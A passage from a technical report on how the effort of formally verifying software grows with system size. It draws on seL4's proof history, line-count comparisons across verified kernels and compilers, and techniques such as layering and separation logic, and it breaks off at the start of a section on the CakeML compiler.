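Using the formula also requires knowing S in advance. The seL4 team did not have a final specification when it began the proof. The first refinement proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half corrected errors, and the others made verification easier. The team also added interrupts, page tables and the deletion of capabilities to the specification during the project, so an estimate from the first draft would have missed them.

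Other software proofs in the Archive of Formal Proofs provide some support for the second step, but Klein and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence outside seL4 for the first and third. In *An empirical research agenda for understanding formal methods productivity*, Jeffery, Staples and colleagues (2015) listed more than thirty questions about productivity and found little evidence on them in earlier literature. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* includes questions the group still wanted to answer, such as how much rework each newly discovered invariant causes and how much longer a proof will take once it has started.

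*Code to Qed, the Project Manager's Guide to Proof Engineering* (2024) offers estimates that do not require data from similar past projects. The authors tried their guidelines on another separation kernel, a small kernel that keeps programs apart. The guidelines may help managers plan, but testing them on one kernel does not provide the missing comparison between projects of different sizes.

### Changes to a verified kernel

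The studies above concern first proofs. A verified system also changes, and each change can invalidate parts of the proof that depend on the old code. The seL4 team has published the cost of several changes:

| Change | Extent | Effort to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day of programming | 2 to 3 days |
| System call that performs a fixed sequence of existing calls | 1 day of design and programming | under 1 person-week |
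| Fast path, an optimised route for common messages | substantial optimisation | 5 person-months |
| Reply capabilities | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell code modified, 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

For local optimisations that left the kernel's visible behaviour unchanged, the effort was roughly proportional to the size of the change. Verification occasionally saved work. In one case, the team used a known invariant to reduce an optimisation from about 20 lines to one.

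Reply capabilities took much more effort for their size. A reply capability allows a program to answer one message. The kernel creates it when the message arrives and deletes it right after use. Creating or deleting any capability is safe only under many conditions, and before this change the kernel had done so only in carefully controlled places. The team now had to prove these conditions for many new paths through the code. Some were false, so the team wrote special proofs or changed existing invariants, then proved the changed invariants again for the whole kernel.

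Klein and colleagues later wrote that this change forced the team to rework 17% of the proof. The original figure, however, measures effort. Re-verification took about one person-year, 17% of the time the original proof took. Either way, the change's share of the proof work was more than three times its share of the code.

Proving new theorems can also require changes to old proofs. Klein and colleagues report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that the confidentiality proof took 40.7 person-months. Of these, 20.4 went into proving confidentiality itself, 18.5 into removing choices that the abstract specification had left open and repairing the correctness proofs accordingly, and 1.8 into a new scheduler. The team still considered this much less work than a proof directly about the C code, which it estimated would have taken at least 20 person-years.

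### New properties, processors and cores

The seL4 proof has grown much faster than the kernel. It had 200,000 lines in 2009. According to the survey *QED at Large* (2020), specifications and proofs together reached 480,000 lines by 2014. Klein and colleagues later put the proof alone at over 600,000, and Klein and Kolanski's *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification* (2021) gave a total of 1 million. The C code remained at about 10,000 lines, so the ratio of proof to code rose from about 20 to about 100.

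Part of this growth comes from support for more processor architectures, which are families of processors with a common instruction set, such as Arm or RISC-V. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* records a full set of proofs for 64-bit RISC-V, as well as correctness proofs for Intel-type 64-bit processors and for Arm with hardware support for virtual machines. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces that Proofcraft, a company run by several members of the seL4 team, has since completed the correctness, integrity and confidentiality proofs for 64-bit Arm.

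The work needed to verify another architecture depends on how much of the existing proof the team can reuse. Suppose *g* lines of proof are independent of the processor and *s* lines are specific to it. For *k* architectures, the total is *g* + *ks* lines if the team separates the two parts, and *k*(*g* + *s*) if it copies and adapts everything. Both totals grow linearly with *k*, but the second grows much faster when *g* is large. Klein and Kolanski report that separating the parts had been effective, although by 2021 the team had done so for only part of the proof. They also found that describing the page tables with a few parameters made the RISC-V proof much faster to complete.

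A platform is a particular chip or board, and one architecture can have dozens of them. Klein reports in the seL4 (2025) summit abstracts that the share of Arm platforms with a verified kernel had risen from 13% to 90% within a year. For one newly added platform, the proofs held without any work by proof engineers. That outcome depended on earlier work to make the proofs less specific to individual platforms, which counts toward the average effort per platform.

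Multicore kernels are harder to verify because one core can change shared kernel data while another is in the middle of an operation. The second core therefore cannot rely on an invariant that is guaranteed only before and after each operation. According to Klein and Kolanski, abstraction does not contain the effects of adding multicore support or mixed-criticality support, which lets critical and less critical programs share a processor. Proofcraft has been working on both. For multicore processors, it is verifying a multikernel, which gives each core its own copy of the kernel so that much of the reasoning about a single core can still apply. Here a design that restricts sharing affects the amount of proof work more than the number of lines of code does.

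### Marginal costs and the scaling exponent

If effort grows as size to the power *p*, adding 1% to the size of a system adds about *p*% to the total effort. A feature of a given size takes the same effort in a small or large system if growth is linear, but if growth is quadratic, the effort rises in proportion to the size of the existing system. One could therefore estimate the exponent from records of the effort per unit of added size, provided that the system grew substantially over the period they cover.

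Most of seL4's history does not meet this condition, because new theorems, architectures and platforms added proof while the kernel stayed almost the same size. The clearest exception is the addition of interrupts, page tables and address spaces, which enlarged the Haskell code by 37%. Re-verification took 32% of the time the team had already spent on verification. Quadratic growth would have required 88%, because 1.37² is about 1.88. Taken at face value, the figures give an exponent *p* of about 0.9, slightly below linear growth.

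This estimate depends heavily on what the earlier effort included. The team had probably spent part of it on learning and on tools it could reuse. If that part was half of the total, the new work added 64% to the other half, and *p* would be about 1.6. The team also had to modify 12% of the existing code, so not all of the work came from growth. This single case is too uncertain to show whether growth is nearly linear or more than halfway to quadratic.

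The new features changed few existing invariants but introduced many new ones, which every kernel operation, old or new, had to preserve. Such additions can take more effort as a kernel grows. But the batched system call interacted little with other features and took less than a week to verify. The exponent for a growing system therefore depends on the mix of features as well as their size. The reply capabilities do not yield an exponent, because the team changed existing behaviour and hardly enlarged the kernel.

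The published figures may also understate the effort a typical change takes. In a January 2015 message on the seL4 Foundation's mailing list, Klein called predicting the effort of re-proof "a bit of a black art" and warned that altering something central could invalidate much of the proof. He added that this had rarely happened, but that the team tried to choose changes compatible with the way seL4 works. It kept some experimental features out of the verified kernel, in some cases for a long time. A team that has to accept whatever changes its customers request would probably need extensive re-proof more often.

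## Comparisons between verified systems

The project records all come from one kernel and one research group. Comparing separate systems could show whether proof size still grows with the square of specification size when the team, tools and design change. In his microkerneldude post of April 2025, Heiser lists the sizes of six verified systems in thousands of lines:

| System | Verification | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof per line of code | Proof per line of specification |
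|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | interactive | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | interactive | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 |
| SeKVM | interactive | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Ironclad | automated | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| Smaller unnamed system | automated | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Larger unnamed system | automated | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

CertiKOS is an operating-system kernel for multicore processors. SeKVM is a version of KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Ironclad is a set of applications whose proofs extend down to the assembly code. The two unnamed systems are written in the programming language Rust and verified with Verus, a tool that passes most proof steps to a solver. Heiser does not name the systems because he wants to spare the researchers whose paper he is criticising.

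### The case against proof-to-code ratios

That paper listed only proof-to-code ratios (lines of proof per line of verified code), a measure Heiser calls meaningless. These ratios made verification appear to have become three or four times as efficient since seL4.

One of his objections to the ratio of proof length to code length is that it ignores how complete the specification is. In his sorting example, the stronger conditions lengthen the proof but not the code, so the weaker result gets the better ratio. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) contains real examples. One 67-line program sorts two sets of list entries separately. Its proof takes 336 lines, a ratio of 5, but shows only that the program always returns a list of the right length. A proof that a 19-line program is exactly correct takes 412 lines, a ratio of 22.

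His other objection is that comparing ratios makes sense only if the relationship is linear. If two equally efficient teams write proofs whose size is 5 times the square of the code size, with both measured in thousands of lines, a system with 1,000 lines of code needs 5,000 lines of proof, and one with 4,000 lines needs 80,000. The ratios are 5 and 20, so the team with the larger system looks a quarter as efficient. Even a linear relationship is not enough if it includes a fixed overhead, which made the smallest seL4 projects look inefficient.

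Heiser's illustration of this point is wrong, though the argument doesn't depend on it. He writes that the surface gravity of planets with equal density would grow with the square of their diameter, but it grows in direct proportion to diameter, so the ratio would be informative in that case.

Heiser considers specification size more important than code size, though he doesn't expect effort to scale linearly with either. Dividing proof size by specification size instead of code size changes how the systems rank. CertiKOS has less proof per line of code than seL4 but twice as much per line of specification.

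### Scaling exponents between pairs

Any two systems give an estimate of the scaling exponent *p*. It is the logarithm of the ratio between their proof sizes, divided by the logarithm of the ratio between their specification sizes. For example, seL4 has 2.9 times as much specification as SeKVM and 6.9 times as much proof, which makes *p* about 1.8. The last column repeats the calculation with code size:

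| Pair | Specification grows by a factor of | Proof grows by a factor of | *p* from specification | *p* from code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeKVM to seL4 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| CertiKOS to seL4 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| SeKVM to CertiKOS | 0.8 | 4.0 | −7.1 | 2.6 |
| Larger unnamed system to Ironclad | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Smaller unnamed system to Ironclad | 5.8 | 6.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Smaller to larger unnamed system | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

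If a quadratic law held across systems, the values in the fourth column would all be near 2. One is 1.8, but the others are scattered. CertiKOS has a smaller specification than SeKVM but four times as much proof, so no rising curve can pass through both. Heiser calls the amount of proof surprising but does not explain it. Concurrency may be part of the reason. According to *CertiKOS* (2017), the kernel uses fine-grained locking, which lets several cores run different parts of it at once. A specification can describe each operation as if it ran alone, but the proof has to consider how operations interleave. SeKVM also runs on several cores, though, so concurrency cannot be the whole explanation.

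Estimates from systems of similar size are also fragile. Rounding in the published figures alone could put the estimate of 2.6 between the larger unnamed system and Ironclad anywhere from 2.3 to 3.0.

Heiser suspects that linear and constant terms explain why the smaller unnamed system has so much proof. Positive terms like these lower the exponent below 2, so they could account for the exponents of 0.6 and 1.1, but not for 2.6.

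For the three interactive systems, code size gives values between 2.1 and 2.6, which look more consistent with quadratic growth than the values from specification size. Heiser notes that a quadratic curve fits these points reasonably well, but he dismisses the comparison because code size does not measure how much the teams proved. He prefers specification size on theoretical grounds, although it fits less well here. Within seL4, specification length rose roughly in proportion to code length, but across these six systems the ratio ranges from 0.2 lines of specification per line of code (CertiKOS) to 1.2 (the smaller unnamed system).

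Fitting a single exponent to all six systems, with different coefficients for interactive and automated proofs, gives a *p* of about 0.9 (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.3). The interval includes no growth, linear growth and quadratic growth.

Six data points like these can show that neither code size nor specification size alone determines proof size. They also suggest that automated verification needs less proof text. Heiser estimates the difference at a factor of about five based on his sample curves, which he does not claim are good predictors. The data cannot distinguish linear from quadratic growth. They are consistent with the quadratic pattern within seL4, because each project could follow a quadratic curve with its own coefficient. Heiser warns against reading too much into so few systems.

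### Atmosphere, xv6 and CompCert

Two later projects report all three sizes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Atmosphere*, describe a microkernel in Rust and Verus. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, in Rocq, with AI agents writing the proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) gives the sizes of an older system, the C compiler CompCert, also verified in Rocq. In thousands of lines, they are:

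| System | Code | Specification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere | 6.0 | 2.9 (system calls only) or 14.3 (all) | 5.8 (hints and proofs) or 20.1 (with all specifications) |
| xv6 | 6.7 | 4.6 (console theorem) or 85 (kernel functions) | 446 (kernel functions) or 1,266 (everything the agents wrote) |
| CompCert | 6 | 4 | 32 |

CompCert has 80% as much specification as seL4 but a fifth as much proof. For the other two systems, the result depends on what one counts.

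Chen and colleagues report a proof-to-code ratio of 3.3 for Atmosphere, but they count specifications as proof. The ratio falls to 2.8 if only the system-call specification is excluded, and to just under 1 if all specifications are. If the specification is 2,900 lines, the exponent between Atmosphere and Ironclad is 2.6 with the largest proof count and 9.2 with the smallest.

Atmosphere may not be an additional system either. After rounding, the ratios that Heiser criticised match a table in *Atmosphere*, a workshop paper by Chen, Li and colleagues (2023). The last two systems in the table are NrOS, another kernel in Rust, and Atmosphere itself. If these are the systems Heiser left unnamed, the 2025 Atmosphere is a later version of one already in his comparison. The 2023 paper gives Atmosphere a ratio of 7.5, while Heiser's updated figures for the larger unnamed system give 2.3.

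The uncertainty is even greater for xv6. The theorem about what the user sees on the console depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, not counting more than 21,000 lines that define the processor's instructions. Of the 4,627 lines, 1,591 state the conclusion and the rest describe the machine and the initial disk. The specifications of individual kernel functions take another 85,030 lines, but nobody has to trust these intermediate steps once the final theorem is proved. If the function specifications count as the specification and the function proofs as the proof, the exponent between seL4 and xv6 is about 0.3. If the console theorem counts as the specification and everything the agents wrote as the proof, the exponent is negative, because xv6 has slightly less specification than seL4 and almost eight times the proof.

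These systems don't make it any clearer how verification effort scales with specification and system size. They do show that an xv6-sized kernel can have far more proof than the quadratic curve through seL4 would predict, if its final theorem is counted as its specification.

### Differences other than size

Projects prove different things about their code. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (2021) reports a proof that SeKVM protects the confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines' data. The CertiKOS proof shows that the kernel behaves as specified. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's xv6 proof goes down to the compiled bytes and covers interrupts, devices and power failures, much of which earlier kernel proofs left as assumptions. It does not show that processes keep making progress or that they cannot leak data to one another.

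Proof size depends on the kind of theorem, even within one project. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified program inside the Linux kernel that checks proofs about other programs before the kernel runs them. Proving that this checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs, takes about four lines of proof per line of code. The proofs that a lower-level version of the checker behaves the same way and stays within its resource limits are fourteen times the size of that version.

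Tools affect the counts too. After finishing the xv6 proof in Rocq, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to port it to Lean. The Lean version was about half as long, though the agent also cleaned up and simplified the proofs. The Rocq version was probably longer than a person would have made it, because the agents often spelled out steps instead of calling Rocq's automatic tools. Spelling out the steps made the proofs faster to check.

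In automated verification, a team can write less proof by giving the solver more time. VeriSMo, another system in Rust and Verus, has a proof-to-code ratio of only 2. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to VeriSMo's simpler behaviour and partly to its team allowing the solver much more time. Checking VeriSMo on a single processor thread takes 61 minutes, compared with three and a half for Atmosphere.

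Design can greatly affect the amount of proof required, even when the tool and the task are nearly the same. NrOS and Atmosphere both verify a page table, the structure that translates a program's memory addresses into physical ones. NrOS uses 5,329 lines of proof for 400 lines of code, a ratio of 13.3, while Atmosphere uses 2,168 for 496, a ratio of 4.4. The NrOS table is recursive, with each level owning the one below, so the proof has to work through the levels one by one. Atmosphere keeps the permissions for all levels in one place. Proving that adding an entry leaves the others unchanged takes about 200 lines in NrOS and 30 in Atmosphere.

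Some projects build on work that their line counts omit. The seL4 figure of 165,000 lines excludes general libraries, and Ironclad builds on Verve, a small operating system from an earlier verification project. Chen and colleagues point out that the Verve proof covers only safety, not whether the system does everything it should. They also report that a new tool, Spoq, cut the effort of verifying SeKVM by 70%.

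Lines of proof are also an unreliable guide to effort across teams. Chen and colleagues give 2 person-years for CertiKOS and 3 for Ironclad. Combined with Heiser's line counts, these figures imply about 47,500 lines per person-year for CertiKOS, 15,000 for seL4 and 11,000 for Ironclad. The exponent between CertiKOS and seL4 is 0.4 when effort is measured in lines of proof and 1.4 when it is measured in person-years. Experience contributes to such differences. The Atmosphere team wrote its kernel three times. One person spent two months on the first version, mainly to learn Verus. The second version took two people eight months. The third added features and took one person four months, with half the code reused.

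Comparing successive versions of one system avoids many of these problems. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a just-in-time compiler, which translates programs into machine code while they run. The first version had 4,400 lines of C and 194,000 lines of proof in Lean. A later version had 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of proof, and the proofs about newly added optimisations grew fastest. The later total combines separate proofs for two types of processor, RISC-V and x86-64. Using the full totals, the exponent relating proof size to code size is 2.3. If the first version covered only RISC-V, the comparable later figure is 221,000 lines of proof and the exponent is 0.3.

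## Why growth can be quadratic, and when modularity prevents it

Comparisons between separate systems do not establish the scaling exponent because the systems differ in many ways besides size. Looking at what a verification team has to do as one system grows shows where quadratic growth could come from and which designs should avoid it.

### Properties times lines

Matichuk gives an informal explanation for the quadratic pattern in his lemma data. Verifying n properties over k lines of code takes about n × k lines of proof. For a fixed list of properties, such as the absence of a few kinds of crash, proof size grows linearly with code size. It grows quadratically if n rises along with k, which happens when each new feature brings its own properties.

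Suppose each feature of a kernel comes with 5 invariants and any feature could break any invariant. A kernel with 10 features has 50 invariants, and the team has to check each one against all 10 features, which makes 500 checks. With 20 features there are 2,000 checks. Each new feature also adds more checks than the one before. The 11th adds 105, because the team checks its 5 invariants against all 11 features and the 50 old invariants against the new feature. The 21st adds 205. If each feature could break only its own invariants, 10 features would need 50 checks and 20 would need 100.

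In 2008, before the seL4 proof was finished, team members Cock, Klein and Sewell conjectured in *Secure Microkernels, State Monads and Scalable Refinement* that the effort so far, about 5 person-years for 100,000 lines of proof, was quadratic in the size of the kernel. Their reasoning, based on experience with that one kernel and not on measurements, was that almost every basic feature of a microkernel relies on properties of almost all the others, so each new invariant requires significant work throughout the kernel. They expected the effort for an independent feature with its own data structure to be proportional to its size, and the effort for a closely connected feature to be proportional to its size times the size of the kernel.

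Cock and colleagues applied the conjecture to the total effort but singled out the invariants as the cause. They wrote that the refinement proof, which compares the two specifications, remained linear in the size of the kernel. Invariants eventually took about 80% of the effort in that stage. If that share grows quadratically and the other 20% linearly, doubling the kernel multiplies the effort by 3.6, an exponent of about 1.85.

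The product n × k describes how the work grows, not the number of lines of proof. Multiplying seL4's 2009 invariant counts by the lengths of the specifications they concern gives 1.4 million pairs of an invariant and a specification line, but the first refinement proof had only 110,000 lines. Most pairs therefore need no proof text of their own. Klein and colleagues (2009) report that Isabelle could often prove automatically that an operation preserves the typing invariants, which require every pointer to refer to an object of the expected kind. The proof was difficult for only two operations: removing an object and reusing its memory for an object of another kind.

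Manual effort remains quadratic if a constant share of all combinations of invariants and operations needs manual work. If each invariant is difficult to prove for only a few operations, however large the system, manual effort grows linearly with the number of invariants.

### Splitting a system into modules

Engineers usually deal with complexity by dividing a system into largely independent modules. Heiser shows in his microkerneldude post how this could reduce verification effort. Let the cost of verifying a specification of size S be aS². Splitting it into k equal modules gives each a specification of size S/k, which costs a(S/k)² to verify. The total for all k modules is

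k × a(S/k)² = aS²/k.

Verifying ten modules therefore takes a tenth as much effort as verifying the undivided system. But effort still grows quadratically if the team always uses ten modules and makes them larger as the system grows. To make the growth linear, the team has to keep the module size fixed at some m and add more modules. Then k = S/m, and the total effort is amS.

Heiser calls this argument vastly oversimplified. Modules differ in size, their combined specifications are almost certainly longer than the specification of the whole, and someone has to prove that the modules together meet the overall specification.

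Unequal module sizes can undo much of the reduction in effort. With a = 1, a system of size 1,000 takes 1,000,000 units of effort to verify as a single piece and 100,000 as ten modules of size 100. If half the system is one indivisible module of size 500 and the rest is five modules of size 100, the total is 300,000, including 250,000 for the large module. If the large module grows in proportion to the system, total effort grows quadratically.

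### The cost of interfaces

A module's proof also has to take account of the interfaces of the modules it uses. The following table continues the example with modules of size 100, counting the interface specifications as part of what each proof has to consider:

| Arrangement | Modules | Size considered per module | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interfaces | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 30 units of neighbouring interface | 10 | 130 | 169,000 |
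| 30 units of neighbouring interface | 20 | 130 | 338,000 |
| 3 units from every other module | 10 | 127 | 161,290 |
| 3 units from every other module | 20 | 157 | 492,980 |

When each module depends only on its neighbours, interfaces add to the verification effort, but doubling the number of modules still exactly doubles the total. When each module depends on every other, the total effort is slightly lower for ten modules but triples when the number of modules doubles. The effort for k modules is then k(97 + 3k)², which eventually grows with the cube of k. Beyond about 1,045 modules, splitting the system this way takes more effort than verifying it in one piece.

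Interfaces also limit how finely a system is worth dividing. If every module needs 30 units of interface regardless of its own size, a system of size 1,000 takes the least effort to verify with modules of size 30, for a total effort of 120,000. Modules of size 10 raise the total to 160,000 because each proof then deals mostly with interfaces.

These totals leave out the proof that the modules together satisfy the overall specification. If one proof has to consider all the interfaces, at 30 units each, the effort is 90,000 for ten modules and 360,000 for twenty, so the growth is quadratic again. The team can avoid this by combining modules in stages. With 100 modules, it can form ten groups of ten, prove a 30-unit interface for each group, and then combine the groups. That takes 11 proofs at 90,000 each, or 990,000 in total, compared with 9,000,000 for a single proof.

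The saving requires that a group of modules have an interface no larger than a single module's. A compiler can meet this condition if its users need to know only that it preserves the meaning of programs, however many steps it takes internally. An operating system that offers more services as it grows needs a longer interface. Large projects such as CakeML and Everest divide their proofs into modules, but how closely they approach linear growth depends on their interfaces.

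### Separation logic

Pointers make it hard to keep interfaces small. Two pointers can refer to the same memory, so a change through one may affect data that another part of the program accesses through the other. Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, gives a compact way to state that pieces of memory do not overlap.

In program logics, {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before command C runs, Q is true afterwards. Separation logic adds the statement P * R, which means that the memory consists of two parts without overlap, one satisfying P and the other R. Its frame rule is:

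from {P} C {Q}, conclude {P * R} C {Q * R},

provided that C does not assign to any variable mentioned in R. For example, let C reverse the list x, and let R state that a separate list y is in ascending order. The proof about C needs to mention only x, and the frame rule then guarantees that y is still in order afterwards.

The frame rule reduces the number of combinations of code and invariant that need their own argument. Under the rule, a piece of code preserves any invariant about memory it does not touch, so a team can verify the code once without knowing which invariants other parts of the system will need. This could save much of the work Klein and colleagues had to do to show that no kernel operation damages the scheduler's linked lists.

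The frame rule helps less when an invariant connects objects in different parts of memory. In seL4, if a reply capability for a thread exists anywhere, that thread must be waiting for a reply. Creating the capability and waking the thread change different objects, but either action can break the invariant, so a proof about either has to cover both objects.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

In assume-guarantee reasoning, a team proves that a component behaves correctly as long as its surroundings satisfy a stated assumption, then proves that the other components satisfy this assumption. Each component's proof uses the assumption instead of the other components' code.

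The argument can become circular if the components' assumptions depend on each other. Suppose two components each copy their input to their output, each receives the other's output as input, and both outputs start at 0. Each component guarantees that its output stays 0 as long as its input has been 0. Together they stay at 0, because neither can be the first to change. Each component also guarantees that its output will eventually be 1 if its input eventually is. This does not imply that either output ever becomes 1, and in fact both stay at 0. Circular assumptions are safe for many guarantees that something never happens, but a guarantee that something eventually happens needs a further argument.

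Gu, Shao and colleagues (2019) use this kind of reasoning for the multicore version of CertiKOS in *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels*. They verify each thread as if it ran alone and represent all other threads by the events they could produce. One lock, for example, works like a ticket queue. A thread takes a number and waits for its turn, and the thread holding the lock advances the current number when it leaves. The proof that the wait ends relies on an assumption about the other threads. The team can combine the proofs for individual threads once it shows that each thread's events are among those the others allow for.

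If every pair of threads needed a separate check, the number of checks would grow quadratically, from 45 for 10 threads to 190 for 20. If all threads follow one common rule, such as always releasing a lock after taking it, the team only needs to check each thread against that rule.

### Abstraction layers

The CertiKOS group organises each kernel as a stack of layers. In *Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers*, Gu, Koenig and colleagues define a verified layer as a lower interface, an upper interface, and a module with a proof that it implements the upper interface using the lower one. The proof ensures that any program that runs safely on the upper interface behaves the same way when it runs with the module on the lower interface. The upper interface therefore has to specify everything about the module's behaviour that a program above it could depend on.

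One example is a module that manages 64 queues of threads as doubly linked lists in C. An intermediate specification keeps the forward and backward links but replaces pointers with numbers. A more abstract specification replaces each set of links with a mathematical list, so removing a thread from a queue means taking the first element. The verification team has to prove that the C functions handle the backward links correctly. Code in higher layers can change the queues only through these functions, so proofs about that code don't involve backward links.

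Layers can also reduce the number of ways threads can interleave. In an example from the 2019 paper by Gu and colleagues, two processors each call an operation that takes a lock, performs two actions and releases the lock. At the bottom layer, one possible run interleaves 13 steps from the two processors, and many other orders are possible. After the team proved the lock works, the top layer treats the whole operation as one event, so only two orders remain, depending on which processor goes first.

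This method restricts how programmers can design the system. Two modules might use the same memory but rely on different invariants about it, so each could break the other's. Gu and colleagues rule this out by requiring the second module either to use the first through its interface or to go below it, in which case the first module's interface may have to change. The layers therefore confine shared state only if the designers can find an order in which each module uses those beneath it only through their interfaces.

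### Global invariants, interruptions and security

seL4's method of reusing memory is hard to split because a fast local check depends on facts about the whole kernel. Before reusing a block of memory, the kernel has to make sure that nothing still refers to objects in it. It does not search the memory for references. It checks only whether the capability for the block has any children in a tree that records which capabilities come from which. According to Klein and colleagues, this is enough because of the following chain of invariants:

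- Any capability to an object in the block is a descendant of the block's capability. If the block's capability has no children, there are no such capabilities.
- Every object that contains references to other objects has a capability somewhere. Objects without capabilities therefore contain no references.
- If one object refers to another, the second leads back to the first, directly or indirectly. An object that contains no references therefore has none pointing to it.

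Any kernel operation that creates, moves or deletes a capability could break this chain. Programmers can sometimes avoid such invariants by adding runtime checks. Cock and colleagues report that the seL4 team did this in places, replacing global assumptions with local checks. But the extra checks take time, and a microkernel has to be fast.

Interruptions create a similar problem. If a kernel operation can pause halfway, it must first leave the kernel in a state that suits any other code that might run, and all such code must restore what the paused operation needs. Each additional pause point therefore interacts with every activity in the system. The seL4 team avoided most of this by disabling interrupts during nearly all kernel operations and allowing pauses at only a few points.

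Some security properties can hold for each part of a system but not for the whole. Suppose one component compares a secret bit with a random bit and outputs 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. A second component outputs the same random bit. Neither output alone reveals anything about the secret, but anyone who sees both can work it out. So besides proving that each component keeps the secret, the team has to analyse how the outputs are related.

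Refinement doesn't automatically preserve confidentiality. A specification may allow a program to output 0 or 1 without saying how it chooses. A program that always outputs a secret bit refines this specification but leaks the secret. The seL4 team therefore had to remove such open choices from the abstract specification to prove confidentiality.

### Can a kernel be split?

Heiser thinks modularity is unlikely to reduce the effort of verifying a system like seL4, because almost everything in the kernel is connected to almost everything else. He jokingly defines a microkernel as what remains after removing all the easy parts of a kernel. He believes that every supposedly similar but more modular system he has seen simplifies the system model in a way that reduces generality, performance or both. He does not name these systems or say how much generality or performance they lose.

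CertiKOS is the main evidence that modularity can prevent quadratic growth. *CertiKOS* describes how more than 30 small layers, each adding one feature, simplify the individual proofs. Gu and colleagues report that their most realistic early kernel had 37 layers, could run Linux as a guest and took less than one person-year to develop. Adding concurrency later took less than two person-years of proof work, according to the 2019 paper. The two person-years that Chen and colleagues give for CertiKOS probably refer only to this later work. Even so, the total of under three person-years is far below the 11 for the seL4-specific proof.

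However, the CertiKOS figures may exclude much of the work on the group's languages, compiler and proof tools, and the two kernels provide different functions. CertiKOS is not simpler in every respect, since its proof covers several processor cores and the original seL4 proof covers only one. The effort figures are also only totals. Testing whether layers make growth linear would require figures for each layer, to see whether later layers took more effort.

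Layering also moves specification text into the interfaces between layers, which size comparisons can leave out. The multicore kernel has 450 lines specifying its system calls and 943 describing the hardware, which add up to almost exactly the 1,400 lines that Heiser lists as the CertiKOS specification. His figure therefore probably omits the interfaces, which would help explain why the kernel seems to have so much proof relative to the size of its specification.

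CertiKOS shows that a verified kernel of several thousand lines can have a layered design. Heiser may still be right about seL4, because seL4 might be impossible to divide in the same way without losing functions or speed.

The effort to verify a whole system need not grow quadratically, even if its kernel is indivisible. Klein and colleagues point out that seL4 leaves decisions about memory allocation to programs outside the kernel. Developers can verify such a program separately and rely on the properties proved about the kernel. In the earlier units, verifying a kernel of size 500 takes 250,000 units of effort once, and each program of size 100 with an interface of size 30 adds 16,900. As long as the kernel and the interfaces stay the same size, the total effort grows linearly with the number of programs.

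### Reusable automation

Another way to reduce proof effort is to automate steps that occur in many proofs. Isabelle users could already write their own proof methods, which are commands that carry out a series of proof steps, but they usually had to write them in ML, the language Isabelle is written in. Matichuk suspected that many users did not know ML well enough, and developed Eisbach with colleagues so that users could write methods in Isabelle's proof language.

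He used Eisbach to write a method for proving that functions in seL4's executable specification refine their abstract counterparts. The method applies the rules for comparing two functions and collects the remaining conditions in one place. In one existing proof, applying four such rules by hand left 15 goals, many of which needed almost the same reasoning. The new method left only one condition and shortened the proof from 38 lines to 10.

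The total length of nine existing proofs fell from 454 lines to 260, or by 43%. (The thesis also gives totals of 475 and 261, but the figures for the individual proofs do not add up to these.) The savings ranged from 21% to 79% and were smaller when most of a proof dealt with conditions specific to the function. The number of explicit references to refinement rules fell from 53 to 7, which should help new team members, who had found the collection of rules hard to learn. The time Isabelle needed to check the proofs hardly changed.

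The method and its supporting lemmas take about 922 lines, but they shortened the nine proofs by only 194 lines in total. At that average saving, the team would need to use the method in about 43 proofs to save as many lines as it added. That is realistic for a development as large as seL4. However, the nine proofs may not be typical, because Matichuk began by looking for proofs that required too much manual work.

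Automation of this kind reduces the effort needed to verify each combination of a property and a line, but not the number of combinations. If the total effort is c × n × k, automation lowers c, and doubling both n and k still quadruples the effort. When effort grows quadratically with system size, a 43% saving across the whole proof would let the team verify a system about a third larger with the same effort.

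Matichuk hypothesises that automation could also make growth linear in some cases. This could happen if a method handled nearly all the combinations for each property without human help, as Isabelle did for seL4's typing invariants in large parts of the kernel, although the computer would still have to check every combination. His trial cannot test this because it compares proofs about one kernel before and after automation, not systems of different sizes. It also covers the refinement part of the proof, which Cock and colleagues had already described as linear, rather than the invariants they thought caused quadratic growth.

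## Case report: the CakeML compiler

If modular verification keeps the growth in effort close to linear, adding a part to a large system should take about as much work as adding the same part to a small one. CakeML is a useful case because its developers have been extending a verified compiler since about 2012. The compiler translates programs into machine code from a functional language, also called CakeML, in the style of Standard ML. The team writes both the compiler and its proof in the interactive theorem prover HOL4.

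*CakeML* (Kumar, Myreen and colleagues, 2014) presented the first version of the compiler, which translated programs into one intermediate language, then into a simple bytecode, and finally into x86-64 machine code. The bytecode made memory management easy to verify, but compiled programs ran slowly. According to *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* (Myreen, 2021), the team then redid almost the entire compiler. Most of what follows concerns this second version.

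### The chain of languages

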